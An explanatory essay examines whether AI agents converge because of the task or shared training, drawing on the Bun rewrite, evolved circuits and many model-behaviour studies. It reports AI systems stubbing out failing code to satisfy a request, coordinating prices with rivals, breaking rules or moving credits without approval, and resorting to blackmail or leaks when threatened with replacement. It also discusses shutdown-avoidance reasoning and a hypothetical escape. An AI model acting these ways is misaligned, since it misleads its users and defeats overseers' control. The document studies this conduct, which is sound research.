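Bun is a widely used program for running and building software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that he had used AI to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust, another programming language, in 11 days.

Many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from mistakes in managing memory, such as using memory after releasing it or never releasing it. In Zig, programmers mostly have to write the code that releases memory themselves. Rust can release it automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. The team could have kept fixing bugs one at a time, or adopted strict rules for its Zig code, which was the plan until then, but people would have had to enforce those rules. Sumner estimates that a complete rewrite by hand would have taken about three engineers a year, during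 which the team couldn't have fixed bugs or added features, and he writes that "we never would've done that."

For the AI rewrite, he supervised about 50 automated workflows using an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

People could have done the rewrite by hand, but AI made it much cheaper and faster. Assuming an engineer costs $200,000 a year, three would cost $600,000, or three to four times the computing bill. AI also cut the time from a year to 11 days, which probably mattered more than the money because the main objection to a rewrite had been a year without other improvements. Two teams with the same bugs and the same goal may now sensibly choose different plans if only one has access to such a model.

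The new plan also needed a reliable way to check the result. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. They make over a million checks, and by the end the new version passed all of them. A project without such tests could get a translation just as quickly but have little idea whether it worked.

The details of the plan were quite similar to what a careful human team would do, partly because Sumner started by asking how a person would do it. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. After one copy of Claude wrote a piece of code, two different copies reviewed it, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Few human teams could spare two people to look for faults in every line of a program this size.

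Using many copies also caused problems that a single programmer wouldn't have. About two minutes into the first full run, copies began running commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work. Giving each copy its own working folder would have filled the disk, so 64 copies shared four folders. Later, when Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which met his request but wasn't what he wanted.

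Sumner isn't neutral, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. His figure of a year to do the work by hand is a guess. He also reports that the rewrite broke 19 things that had worked, all since fixed. But people do use the rewritten version, since Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun.

### Winning at chess off the board

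The Bun team already knew about the plan it eventually chose, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that real problems also offer many plans that nobody has thought of. He claims that almost every real problem is, or for all we know could be, a rich domain like the opening of a Go game, because most things in the real world affect many others.

Yudkowsky describes a chess game between real people in a real room. A player could choose moves likely to fool this particular opponent, or try to annoy her. He could bribe her with candy or an offer to lose future games, drug her, shoot her, or switch the pieces while she isn't looking. He could also bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if she had cheated. In Yudkowsky's most elaborate example, a machine makes badly designed circuits behave like a radio, connects to a nearby wireless network, and builds a more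 intelligent machine on the internet. A player might also find an entirely different way to get whatever he wanted from winning.

The list shows that the rules of chess cover only a small part of what can happen in a game. But most of the plans require abilities that not every player has. A program that can only display its next move can't give anyone candy. Many of the plans also work only for certain goals. Secretly switching pieces doesn't help someone who wants to win by the rules, though it might help someone who only wants the prize money. Human players know about most of these options and very rarely use them. The range of plans a problem allows is therefore better evidence of what a planner could do than of what it will do.

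Yudkowsky also gives a more precise and more modest version of the claim, because "almost all" is vague. He thinks we should assign a probability of at least 1/3 to people being unable to foresee every strategy a superintelligence might use, unless its options are about as limited as those of a machine that only reports which theorems have proofs.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

Even simple searches have found solutions that rely on features their designers hadn't considered. Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to configure part of a chip whose small cells can be reconnected by a computer. The circuit had to distinguish a signal of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using only 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the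 signals repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson began with 50 random configurations. He tested each on the real chip, scored how well its output separated the two signals, and bred the next generation mainly from the best ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly.

Only 32 of the circuit's cells affected how well it worked, and some of those had no wired path to the output. When Thompson held the outputs of these unconnected cells constant, the circuit worked less well. He thought they might affect nearby cells through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Human designers normally avoid such effects. They can't calculate everything at once, so they have to divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts interact. So some features of ordinary circuits come from the limits of the people who design them, much as Griffiths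 would expect.

Conventional designs have advantages for other kinds of designer too. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly only within about the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. It scored about 7% worse on another part of the same chip, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson planned to test future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures. Circuits evolved to work in all those conditions might be closer to conventional designs, because they couldn't rely on the peculiarities of one chip.

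Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report a real case that resembles Yudkowsky's radio. Layzell tried to evolve ten-transistor circuits whose output rose and fell 25,000 times a second. Half of his 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits scored well without producing a stable signal of their own. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring rewarded any strong output, even noise, to help evolution get started, and it sampled the output for only two milliseconds. Other circuits stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

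Layzell's radio is much simpler than a machine that breaks into a wireless network. It also met the scoring criteria without doing what he wanted, whereas Thompson's circuit solved the problem. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced such a radio, because the people who write a simulation decide in advance which outside influences it includes. The hide-and-seek agents could exploit only what was in their simulated world, but a circuit on a workbench can use anything in the room that affects it.

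*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories like these from researchers who work with digital evolution, chosen from 90 submitted after a call on mailing lists. In some, programs exploited software bugs or earned high scores in ways the researchers hadn't intended. In others, programs arrived at solutions surprisingly similar to those in nature. The collection therefore contains evidence both for and against the idea that separate searches converge. It doesn't show how often either happens, because Lehman and colleagues were looking for good stories.

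### Constraints that every planner faces

Even when problems are rich, some constraints apply to every planner. A commenter on Bensinger's essay expected AI to give excellent advice on spending research money and to help write better laboratory procedures. But they noted that if a centrifuge takes at least an hour to run, no amount of intelligence will make it finish sooner.

A clever planner may still need fewer hours. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, and a one-hour centrifuge run can detect the contamination even in a mixture of many samples. With one centrifuge, testing the samples one by one could take 999 hours. If each run instead tests a mixture of half the remaining samples, it rules out about half of them, and ten hours are enough. With ten centrifuges, one hour is enough. The planner gives each sample a ten-digit binary number and, for each digit, tests a mixture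 of all the samples with a 1 in that place. The contaminated sample's number has a 1 in each place where the mixture tests positive and a 0 everywhere else. No method that relies on a centrifuge run can take less than an hour.

Parallel work helps less when each experiment depends on the one before. Thompson's experiment took two to three weeks, mostly because each test of a circuit took five seconds. If he had tested all 50 circuits in a generation at once on identical chips, the tests for 5,000 generations would still have taken about seven hours, since each generation came from the previous one. Some results are also slow to appear. To learn whether a drug is safe after ten years, researchers can look for early warning signs, but they then have to trust those signs.

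No ability can get around physical law. A signal sent halfway around the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres, takes at least 67 milliseconds, whoever sends it. But people can be wrong about what physical law rules out, like those who thought Thompson's task was impossible.

A planner can get around a scarce input if it can find a substitute or make do with less. Running more copies of a planner doesn't supply more of the inputs they need. For example, Sumner's 64 copies of Claude shared one machine, and a single slow search could freeze its disk for minutes. If a scarce input has no substitute, getting some of it is a landmark, a step every working plan must include, and an observer can learn something by watching who buys it.

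Other agents are a less predictable constraint because they can respond to a new ability. Tournament organisers who catch one player bribing a referee will watch the next player more closely. Being faster or better at hiding may let a planner act before others can react, but the advantage shrinks as others gain the same ability. If every trader can react within a tenth of a second, that speed no longer gives anyone an edge. People can also ignore good advice. The commenter who mentioned the centrifuge expected the bad incentives in research funding to persist even if AI could show exactly where the money should go.

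These constraints make fewer steps unavoidable than it might seem. A planner doesn't have to run the centrifuge for an hour if another instrument can give the same answer sooner. It doesn't even have to find the contaminated sample if it can throw away all 1,000 and start again.

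## Whether AI agents behave alike because of the task or because of shared training

AI agents can act alike because they face the same constraints, but they also act alike when nothing in the task requires it. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 language models to pick a word, and 27 of them answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries, though thousands of other words would have done just as well. Different companies made the models but trained them on overlapping collections of human text with similar methods, which may explain the agreement.

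When models agree on a more serious task, shared training is only one possible cause. The task may have one clearly best plan, or researchers may have set up a scenario with only one or two courses of action. Shared training could produce the agreement if people have written far more about one plan than about its rivals, or if developers have rewarded the same kind of conduct. A future system built differently should behave the same way if the task is responsible, but may not if training is.

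### A comparison that would separate the causes

One could start by giving the same models a different task, such as one where a model scores a point only if it picks a word that no other model picks. A model that keeps answering "serendipity" has a habit that the task doesn't explain, while one that switches to an obscure word is responding to the task. One could then give the same task to models trained on different text by different methods. If they still agree, shared training becomes a less likely explanation.

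Human text is the hardest part of training to vary, because every large language model has learned from a great deal of it. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, so comparing it with Go professionals made it easier to separate the effects of the task from those of shared training. Researchers can include such learners when the task is a game or a market with a numerical score, but they can't easily do so for answering emails or following a company's rules, because the learner would first have to learn to read.

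The two causes can also work together. Suppose a task offers ten options, three of which are equally good and better than the rest. Two agents that choose at random from all ten agree 10% of the time, and two that choose at random from the best three agree 33% of the time. If shared training makes both agents prefer the same one of those three, they always agree. Neither cause explains this agreement alone, because the task only limits the good options to three and the training determines which of them both agents choose.

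### Similar answers to open questions

One way to look for the effects of training is to use requests with many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 such requests, including one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar two answers were, with 1 for a perfect match. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

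Some answers matched almost word for word. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page, and a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. The task didn't require those phrases. Jiang and colleagues say the exact causes are unclear, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote.

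The similarity scores are harder to interpret than the matching phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, because both answers are short English metaphors about time. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained.

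Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. The models may be reproducing a human habit, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but gave up on using them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. However, Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) quote in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do.

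Schaeffer and colleagues also kept the same models and changed the wording of the task. With the most effective new wordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. They could classify fewer answers under the new wordings, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Still, the models evidently could produce other ideas but tended not to when the request was plain.

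### Shared mistakes

Two models that give the same correct answer may agree only because it is correct. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one with answers from 349 models and the other from 71.

| Models compared | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
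|---|---|---|
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |

The high agreement doesn't have to come from shared training, because some wrong answers attract more mistakes than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a similar measure. Suppose a question has three wrong options and one attracts about 75% of all mistakes. When two models both answer wrongly, they will choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time even if their errors are independent, which is the same rate as for the 71 models.

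Comparing pairs of models on the same questions gives better evidence about training. On the larger leaderboard, after allowing for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. Both effects are much smaller than the 30-point gap between the observed and random rates of agreement. Most of that gap must come from something that models from different companies share, which could be the questions or the human text they learned from.

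Two models on the other leaderboard, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Tempting wrong answers can hardly explain such a close match, so the models probably share an origin that neither company has announced.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. It measures an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, so errors tend to move together even when forecasts don't. If half the questions end in yes, and two people make unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their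 errors will have a correlation of 0.80. The reported correlations are compatible with shared training, but they are weak evidence for it.

Some models err differently from others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a group of models whose deviations across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90. On the same tasks, the correlation between Claude's deviations and Gemini's was only 0.12.

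### The same models in different games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against each other and against programs with fixed rules. In games where players gain by making matching choices, the models' scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. In the prisoner's dilemma, their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

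The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the two planners' conflict over steel, with cooperating corresponding to sharing and defecting to attacking. Over ten rounds, cooperating early may work well if the other player reciprocates. Several strategies are reasonable, and a model's developer was the best predictor of which one it used. Anthropic's four most capable models in the study cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 6.3% and 1.5% of the time.

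The models behaved differently even in the last round, when nobody can retaliate and defecting always earns more points. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. The environment had one best move for maximizing points, so the models that cooperated either had other goals or didn't reason about the last round that way.

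These results fit the idea that agreement depends on how many good options a task allows. But every model was trained on human text, probably including textbooks on game theory, so the close scores in the other games could come from either the task or this shared training. The scores also measure different things on different scales, so a narrow range on one can't be directly compared with a wide range on another.

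### Prices set without human examples

Some pricing experiments use learners that were not trained on human text. In these experiments, two or more sellers repeatedly set prices, and those that charge less attract more buyers. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more by changing its price alone if the market lasted only one round. All the sellers would earn more if they kept prices higher, but each would then have an incentive to undercut the others.

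*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) recounts a study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) of pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each action will eventually earn. After long training, the programs kept prices above the competitive level. They responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them again. Nobody had told the programs to do this or shown them how human cartels work, so the market and the learning method were enough to produce this behavior.

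Fish and colleagues put language models in the same kind of market. In their main experiment, they told each GPT-4 seller to maximise long-run profit and let it see recent prices but not send messages. The sellers reached above-competitive prices within 300 rounds. They also tended to answer low prices with low prices, much as the Q-learning programs had. The main result held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

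Two kinds of learner with such different histories settled on this strategy, which is good evidence that the task favours it but not that the task requires it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven learning programs that weren't trained on human text, in a market where the products were identical and the cheaper seller took every sale. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended up at about the competitive price after ten million rounds, but two copies of one program, UCB, kept prices close to the maximum.

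Language models could reach either result in that market when given different information and available actions. When Bichler and colleagues gave them a detailed history of both sellers' prices and asked for a single price each round, they kept prices high. When the models instead received a summary and chose a set of probabilities for the next 25 rounds, two of them moved towards the competitive price. In markets that mixed several arrangements, one model sometimes kept its price high while another regularly undercut it.

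| Sellers | Learned from human text | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Two Q-learning programs (Calvano and colleagues) | No | Above the competitive price, after long training |
| 28 pairings of seven learning programs (Bichler and colleagues) | No | About the competitive price in 25 pairings |
| Two language models that choose a price each round (Fish and colleagues) | Yes | Above the competitive price within 300 rounds |
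| Two language models that set probabilities from a summary (Bichler and colleagues) | Yes | Close to the competitive price |

The wording of the instructions matters too. Fish and colleagues compared a prompt that repeated the aim of long-run profit with one that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but sellers given the first prompt charged more and wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller then charged more. The test shows that the notes influenced the price, but Fish and colleagues leave open whether the worry about price wars came from business books, later training or something else.

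How similar the sellers are can affect the prices they set. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar market with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. Two sellers told to care about long-run profit reached prices 22% above the competitive level. When a larger language model was paired with a smaller one, prices were still 21% above it, but when a language model faced a Q-learning program, they were only 2% to 8% above it. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate.

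A strategy may spread partly because the agents in a market resemble each other. Each seller is part of the other's environment, and keeping prices high works better when the other seller is likely to do the same. An experiment that pairs two copies of one model can't show whether the market favours high prices in general or only when the sellers are alike.

Sellers that can talk to each other can agree on prices more directly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) relays a February 2026 report by the company Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, a simulated business contest. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". This shows that a language model can come up with price-fixing without anyone asking for it. But price-fixing is an old human practice that the model's training data must have included, and one model's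 conduct doesn't show what others would do.

### Tests of instrumental convergence

If most goals call for means such as survival and resources, language models might favour those means whoever trained them. He and colleagues (2025) built InstrumentalEval to test this, using 76 tasks that cover six kinds of behaviour, including avoiding shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted conduct. A second language model judges whether each answer contains reasoning of that kind. He and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, makes such reasoning more common.

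In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly available model, on the same 76 tasks, varying only how far its training had gone. The later training rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
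|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

All these versions had the same pretraining on human text and faced the same tasks, so the later training must have changed the rate. Its effect grew at first and then reversed. A larger version of the model also had a lower rate at the end of reinforcement learning than before it.

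The exact percentages are less certain. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reason at greater length, some may reach the limit before they mention a plan that the judge would count. A model that writes about avoiding shutdown also might not do anything to avoid it.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested actions instead. It gave ten models seven office and computing jobs, such as keeping a service running on a limited budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which usually broke a rule and often involved taking resources or interfering with a control. The researchers changed one feature of the job at a time and recorded what the agent did to the simulated system, with 210 runs per version.

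| Version of the job | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rule forbids the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but the agent learns that success is critical | 4 |
| Same as the first, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| Rule permits the shortcut, which is useful | 17 |
| Rule permits the shortcut, which is useless | 1 |
| Rule forbids the shortcut, official procedure can't succeed | 37 |

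Agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. They were also much more likely to break the rule when they couldn't finish the job any other way. This supports part of the case for instrumental convergence, since the agents' behaviour depended on what would work. These results don't show that agents with different final goals would converge, because the researchers chose the goal for each job.

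In the last version, the shortcut was a landmark, a step that every successful plan had to include, yet the agents took it in only 18% of runs. Some may have looked for it and failed. Others found the official route blocked and stopped. The environment determined what agents had to do to succeed, but not whether they would do it. In one budget job, GLM-5.1 moved credits from another team without approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

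The models also differed greatly in how often they took the shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of all its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. No other model exceeded 6.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Because all ten models faced the same jobs, these differences must come from the models or from how they interacted with the software that ran them. The job mattered a lot too, with three of the seven jobs accounting for 85% of the shortcuts.

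Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three jobs that had produced most of the shortcuts. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle reduced the number to four. A reminder of the rule had the same effect, although it gave them no new way to finish the job.

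### A scenario with few alternatives

Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models in fictional companies where an AI assistant faced a serious threat, such as replacement. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, some models resorted to extortion or leaked information, and others refused. Similar harmful behaviour in models from competing developers might seem to show that the task pushes any capable agent towards it.

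One objection is that the researchers built the scenario to leave few alternatives. If a story gives an assistant a threat, a way to remove it and little else to do, several models may remove the threat that way because the story suggests it. They may also recognise a familiar kind of fiction and continue it as a human writer would. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of what they would do in an ordinary office, where they could ask for advice or object.

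A scenario with only two options can make agreement common by chance alone. If each of 16 models independently had an 80% chance of choosing the harmful option, about 13 would choose it on average, but the same models might choose very differently if there were ten options. A defender of the two-option design can answer that refusing was always possible, and that testing how a system behaves under pressure requires applying some. This is a good answer if the question is whether a model would ever act harmfully, but it doesn't help determine whether models converge.

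The follow-up with the Gemini models suggests how to test the objection. Researchers could add a workable alternative to the scenario and see whether agreement falls. They could also remove the benefit of the harmful act and keep everything else the same, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with their shortcuts. If models still committed the act, the wording of the story or a habit from training would explain it better than the demands of the task.

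*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) later replicated two of the scenarios, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage, and found much less harmful conduct. Every model clearly refused to take part in the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models mostly refused, or hedged in answers that were cut off at the length limit. The scenarios' basic structure was therefore not enough to make every capable model act harmfully.

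The newer models might still behave badly in other scenarios. The original scenarios were public, and developers may have trained later models to handle them. If so, several models could refuse for the same reason that several pick "serendipity", which is that their training included similar material. The replication recommends harder scenarios that are less widely known. Shared training can make models agree on good conduct as easily as on bad, and in either case the agreement may not extend to an unfamiliar task.

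### Whether more capable models agree more

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after allowing for their company, architecture and size where these were known. They also report that Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. This is the clearest evidence that agreement has risen with capability, but it has more than one possible explanation.

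Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of the rise. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with three wrong options, and the key is wrong on three questions that every model answers correctly. Two weak models marked wrong on the same 40 questions will agree on those three and, if they guess, on about a third of the other 37, or 38% in all. Two strong models marked wrong on the same ten will agree on 53%. The strong models' errors look more alike because a larger share of them are correct answers marked wrong. Tempting wrong options could have a similar effect, since strong models make fewer of the easier mistakes and most of their remaining errors are on questions that mislead every model.

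Studies of open-ended behaviour compare models over time more often than by capability. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared 32 models from six families on 10,000 prompts and found that the families' answers had become more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found a weaker trend in one-word answers from 58 models by six large developers. Later releases tended to give more common answers, but the trend was no longer statistically clear after the researchers separated small models from large ones. Claude models followed the trend at first but later departed from it.

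In Affonso's games, the cooperation rates of OpenAI's and Google's small models moved in opposite directions. Between successive generations, OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Google's models ended up cooperating more than OpenAI's, and the gap between them was wider than before, although both companies' models had presumably become more capable.

A model's capability is also hard to separate from its release date. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examined how sixty models responded when a user pushed them to give way. Newer models held their position more often, but capability and release date had a correlation of 0.92, so the study couldn't show which mattered. Newer models also learn from newer text, some of it written by other models, and their developers can copy each other's methods.

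Parikh found a similar pattern. Whether a model held its position depended mainly on its generation, but how it did so depended on the company that built it. Models can therefore become more alike in what they achieve while still differing recognisably in how they do it.
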